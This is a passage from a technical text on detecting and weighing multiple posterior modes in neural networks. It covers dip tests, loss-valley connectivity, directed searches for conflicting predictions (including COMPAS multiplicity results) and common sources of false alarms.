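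For two tight, widely separated clusters, the dip is about half the fraction of values in the smaller cluster. Two equal clusters give 0.25, the maximum, and a 90–10 split gives 0.05. But the dip of n different values is never below 1/(2n), and a single value far from all the others contributes exactly this minimum. The test therefore cannot detect a second mode that only one run has reached, however different its prediction is. With five or ten networks, a plot of the individual outputs is more useful than the test.

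Adding many draws from around each network does not solve this. In the earlier one-unit network whose outputs were spread evenly from 0 to 0.99, suppose five runs end at random points in this range and the draws around each have a standard deviation of 0.02. A thousand draws from each run would form several sharp peaks, and the dip test would reject a single peak with a very small p-value, even though the peaks only mark where the five runs ended. The test needs one output from each of many runs, or draws from chains that move freely through the posterior.

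The next step is to look for weights that fill the gap. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model, in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference.

For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10, β = 0.4 with D = 5, and β = 0.7 with D = 2 all give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. They predict that 30, 15, and 4.5 percent of the population, respectively, will be infected at the peak. These pairs lie on a continuous curve of good settings, along which the predicted peak takes every value between 4.5 and 30 percent. Two training runs that ended at the first and third pairs would seem to have found separate modes, even though the curve connects them.

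A loss barrier on the straight line between two neural network solutions may only mean that their hidden units are in a different order, so it is a poor test of whether the solutions make different predictions. Fort and colleagues started from points on this line and reduced the training loss from each, which led to a curved path of low loss. Accuracy stayed almost constant along this path while the predictions changed.

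If the predictions fill the gap, the networks belong to one connected valley. The uncertainty is still real, and a Gaussian at one end may miss most of it, as it does for the ring-shaped posterior described earlier. If the search finds no good intermediate weights, the evidence for separate modes is stronger but not conclusive, because the search may have missed a path that connects the networks.

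### Is the second mode large enough to matter?

The formula for between-mode variance gives the weight a second mode needs to increase the variance by a given amount. For predictions of 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, a weight of about 1 percent is enough to double the variance. If the predictions differ by only 0.5, the second mode can add at most 0.0625 to the variance, and it needs a weight of 20 percent to double the variance.

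The share of runs that reach a mode depends on how the starting values are chosen, so it can't substitute for the mode's weight. In the epidemic example, D'Amour and colleagues changed the distribution of starting values for D and got a different distribution of forecasts from the same data. Estimating the weight from the height and curvature of each peak is better in principle but unreliable for large networks.

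If the modes' weights are too uncertain to estimate, we can still give a range for the between-mode variance. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) adapts a worst-case measure to regression by finding the weights on a set of nearly optimal models that maximize the variance of their predictions. At a single input, the maximum variance is Δ²/4, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest predictions. For predictions of 1 and −1, the between-mode variance is therefore between 0 and 1. This range is wide, but it is more informative than treating the runs' equal shares as posterior probabilities.

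### Searching for disagreement directly

Repeated training reveals disagreement only by chance. A directed search instead starts with a chosen input and looks for weights that change the prediction there as much as possible while barely changing the training loss.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, developed an exact test for linear classifiers. For each person in a dataset, their method finds the most accurate classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction from the best classifier's. If the two classifiers' error rates are within a chosen tolerance of each other, the person's prediction is ambiguous. The method uses integer programming, which can prove that no other linear classifier making the opposite prediction is more accurate.

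One dataset contained 5,380 people from the COMPAS records, which researchers use to study predictions of rearrest. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 44 percent of people had an ambiguous prediction. A single alternative classifier within the tolerance changed the predictions for 17 percent. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, which takes less computation, but this revealed conflicts for only 10 percent of people. They conclude that such ad hoc comparisons can detect conflicting predictions but cannot prove that there are none.

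Part of this ambiguity arises because the task is hard. The best classifier was wrong about 32.7 percent of the training examples, so another classifier could make different mistakes and do equally well. Marx and colleagues prove that a classifier whose error rate is within a tolerance ε of the best one's can conflict with it on at most 2R + ε of the training examples, where R is the best classifier's error rate. For a neural network that classifies every training example correctly, this limit is ε, so the search has to target new inputs.

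*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) does this for neural networks. Its search pushes the prediction at a test input toward a chosen class and adds a penalty if the training loss exceeds that of a reference network by more than a set amount, called the slack. The penalty grows as the search proceeds. Because repeated searches tend to find similar networks, the method runs a separate search for each class.

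The one-weight model f(x; w) = w² + wx shows why the penalty should start weak. At x = 1, the network at w = 1 predicts 2. If the total training loss may rise by at most 2 nats, a search that starts there and never exceeds this limit can lower the prediction only to 1.69. The other mode, at w = −1, predicts 0, but a barrier of 50 nats separates the two modes. If the search instead minimizes the prediction plus the excess loss times a factor below about 0.026, gradient descent crosses the barrier. Raising the factor afterward moves the weight into the region around −1.

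A quadratic approximation provides a baseline for judging the result. If the posterior were a single Gaussian and s(x) were the standard deviation of the linearized prediction, a slack of ε nats would allow a change of at most

√(2ε) · s(x)

In the one-weight model, s(1) = 0.15, so a slack of 2 nats allows a change of 0.30, close to the actual 0.31. A change of 2 is far too large for one Gaussian to explain.

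The baseline also shows that, with a generous slack, a large change in the prediction isn't evidence of a second mode. With 50,000 training examples, a slack of 0.001 nats per example is 50 nats in total, so the search could move the prediction by ten standard deviations even if the posterior had only one mode. A slack of 2 nats in total, or 0.00004 per example, corresponds to two standard deviations.

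*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the examples whose predicted risk can change by at least a chosen amount. Counting changes of class is a crude measure for predicted probabilities because, with a threshold of 0.5, it includes a change from 0.51 to 0.49 but misses one from 0.51 to 0.95.

A directed search can show that a conflicting network exists without showing that it is probable. Marx and colleagues warn that samples from a posterior can understate the number of conflicts because they do not include every competing model. Omitting some models may be correct for a Bayesian prediction, since a network with negligible posterior probability should have negligible influence. The 2023 method partly addresses this by weighting each network by its likelihood, but it leaves out the width of the peak.

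### False alarms

Unfinished training is the most common reason for runs to disagree without a second mode. If one run of the one-weight model stops at w = 0.7 and another reaches w = 1, they predict 1.19 and 2 at x = 1. The first run's training loss is 13 nats higher, so comparing losses would reveal the problem. Continuing training would also show whether the disagreement shrinks.

Unfinished training does not always show in the loss. In a direction where the data loss is flat, only the weight penalty moves the weights, and it acts slowly. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.0001, halving the distance from the optimum takes about 69,000 steps. Until then, the networks keep much of the difference between their random starts, and their predictions can disagree at new inputs. The same happens in a linear model with more weights than examples,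 even though its posterior is a single Gaussian.

If training continues long enough, all runs of that linear model reach the same MAP estimate and the disagreement disappears. But the posterior is still as wide as the prior in the flat directions. Agreement between trained networks therefore shows only that they reached the same peak, not that the posterior uncertainty is small.

Sommer and colleagues suggest tracking, for each sampling run, the log probability of held-out data, averaged over all draws so far. A run is ready for comparison when this average levels off. Runs that level off at clearly different values are worth checking, because one may be stuck in a region that fits the data badly.

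Underestimating W also inflates the ratio. If a Laplace approximation leaves out most of the weights and captures only a tenth of the variance around a network, V/W is ten times too large. Repeating the calculation with a different approximation, or with a few short sampling runs, shows how much the result depends on W.

Fort and colleagues found that two training runs on a graphics processor gave slightly different predictions even though they started from the same weights and used the training data in the same order. On Google's TPUs, such runs were identical. Training the same network twice with the same seed gives a baseline for this numerical variation.

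Finally, the runs must share one posterior, so they can differ in starting weights, optimizer or data order, but not in architecture, weight penalty or training data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses a self-consistency measure that compares models trained on different samples of the same size. This measure is useful for judging how arbitrary a decision is, but it does not separate the effect of new data from disagreement between modes.

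### Errors that all runs share

Runs that differ only in their random seed can all miss the same mode. If every starting weight in the one-weight model is between 0 and 1, training always ends at w = 1, even over a thousand runs. The formula (1 − q)ᴷ still holds, but q is zero, so it equals 1 for any number of runs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* describes the models found by retraining as only those that the chosen training procedures can reach. Varying the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the optimizer widens the search with little extra computation.

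Pretraining is a stronger shared influence. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. They measured how closely each network's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and differed between pretrained copies by more than variation in fine-tuning could explain. An ensemble fine-tuned from one copy would have missed part of this range.

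A directed search depends less on the starting point because it pushes toward a different prediction, but it usually begins from a trained network and can get stuck nearby. Combining it with new random starts is safer than relying on either alone.

All runs can also share an error because the training data support it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. If the marks predict the diagnosis throughout the training data, networks that use them fit better than networks that don't, and the exact posterior also gives those networks more probability. Correcting this error would take images in which the marks do not predict the diagnosis, and finding more modes would not help.
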